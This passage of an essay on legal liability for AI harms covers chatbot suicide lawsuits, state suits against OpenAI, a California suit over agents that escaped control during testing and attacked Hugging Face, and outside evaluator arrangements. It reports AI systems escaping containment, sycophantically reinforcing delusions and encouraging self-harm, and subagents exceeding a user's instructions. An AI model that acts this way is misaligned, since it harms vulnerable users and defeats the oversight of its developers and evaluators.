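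The first important test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on the company's Character.AI service. Garcia alleged that the product was defective and had drawn him into a harmful relationship. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech and allowed most of the claims to proceed. Garcia could therefore win if she proved her allegations, but Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went to trial.

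In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says the boy had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he violated its terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

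OpenAI's defence resembles the one that failed in K.G.M.'s case, since both rely on problems that began before the person used the product. OpenAI can also draw on a record of what its product told this particular user. That record could count against the company too, because it would include any harmful answers. No comparable record exists for a feed, so a claimant has to reconstruct years of scrolling.

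People who sue under general law don't always win. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented a claim that he had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because the one journalist who saw the claim hadn't believed it and partly because OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Critics see that warning as shifting responsibility to users.

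In November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline later argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812. It decided the case using only the ordinary law on careless statements.

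### The allegations against OpenAI

State governments began to use general law against chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky was first, suing Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging a defective product, negligence and deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable as the company's founder and chief executive. Such a ruling would be a literal application of Davies's law, because it would make the person who could have changed a decision answer for it.

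Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also allege that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

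*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has protections for young people "that many other AI products lack". OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate it. The states doubt that this version is any safer. OpenAI also wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

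The Federal Trade Commission is also relying on an old power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency has demanded documents from both companies. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records its users would never see, though it isn't an accusation.

California departed furthest from the usual consumer complaint when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on a state law against unfair competition and on the law of public nuisance. A public nuisance, such as a polluted river, interferes with rights a whole community shares. Local governments in California had already used the doctrine against makers of lead paint, three of which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

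The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the state can prove that gap, it matters more to a claim of deception than the attack itself, because a company can honestly fail to foresee what its agents will do but knows how many incidents it has counted.

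OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The first point is fair as a complaint about enforcement, since other companies' models have escaped from tests too. But a common practice can still be careless. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That precedent doesn't decide California's claims, which aren't for negligence, but it shows that general law can hold companies to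 a higher standard than their competitors meet.

The penalties are uncertain because they depend on how a court counts violations. California can ask for $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it found that each defendant committed one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. California is also asking for any profits derived from the alleged violations and for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and these could matter more than the penalties.

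### When nobody gave the order

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, doubt that existing law can cope with AI agents. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. Because the agent acted on its own, the user and the developer each have a defence. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can argue that it sells a general tool with many legitimate uses.

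They also cite the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In another example of the moral crumple zone, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and instead charged the safety driver, the person nearest to the accident.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI agent behaved to find out what people had chosen, rather than treat the agent as a legal person. The goals it pursued would be evidence about intent, what it could predict about foresight, and its safeguards about how careful its makers had been. They point out that the problem is old, since enslaved people had no legal standing under Roman law, but the business they conducted could make their masters liable.

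The gap they describe is widest where the law requires a guilty mind, as it usually does for crimes. A negligence claimant has to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care against a kind of harm it should have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's weeks of warnings make that plausible. A company would have a much better excuse if apparently harmless training data had given its model a bad character, as in some experiments on emergent misalignment. Under existing law, nobody may be at fault for that kind of harm, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer should pay even when it has been careful.

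### New rules and the cases they would have changed

Under its AI Act, the EU has banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban fits the view that the technology is the problem, because it prohibits something software can do, whoever owns it. If it had applied a year earlier, European regulators could have acted against Grok's image tool directly instead of investigating how well X had assessed its risks. Much would still have depended on how they treated a general image editor that people used for this purpose. xAI's main rivals already refused such requests without a ban, so the ban's practical effect would have been to make xAI behave more like them.

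The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems are closer to the institutional diagnosis. They apply to uses such as hiring, lending and public benefits, whether or not the software is generative. They require records and human oversight. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

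These duties would probably not have applied to Robodebt, even though the Act names systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's pay into 26 equal parts, as Robodebt did, is such a rule. A law requiring a named official to justify every automated debt would have covered Robodebt without needing to mention AI.

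The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It updates general law to treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, so a European family could bring a claim like the Raines' under it. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely but the product's complexity makes full proof excessively difficult.

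These evidence rules address an institutional problem that complex technology makes worse. In a civil claim over Horizon, rules like the directive's would have pressed the Post Office and Fujitsu to produce their fault records. But even if the directive had applied in Britain, the sub-postmasters could not have used it to recover the money they paid to cover false shortfalls, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

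Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These laws fit the novelty claim because a machine must be able to reply before it can respond badly to someone who has just confided in it.

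Both laws are narrow, though. Neither prohibits flattery, so neither would have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025. California's law bars a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users it knows are minors, or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and some of those conversations could have stayed within that law. General rules against unfair practices are vaguer, so they can cover conduct that no legislator thought to list.

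The newest arrangement relies on agreements between companies and outside evaluators, not on law. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and the next month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The evaluators can publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

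This follows the institutional diagnosis, since it adds an outsider who can ask questions without changing the models. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator already working there in June might have learned of the alarm on the 27th and asked why the tests were continuing. If OpenAI had continued anyway, the evaluator could have published a report but not ordered a halt. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can shut the bank.
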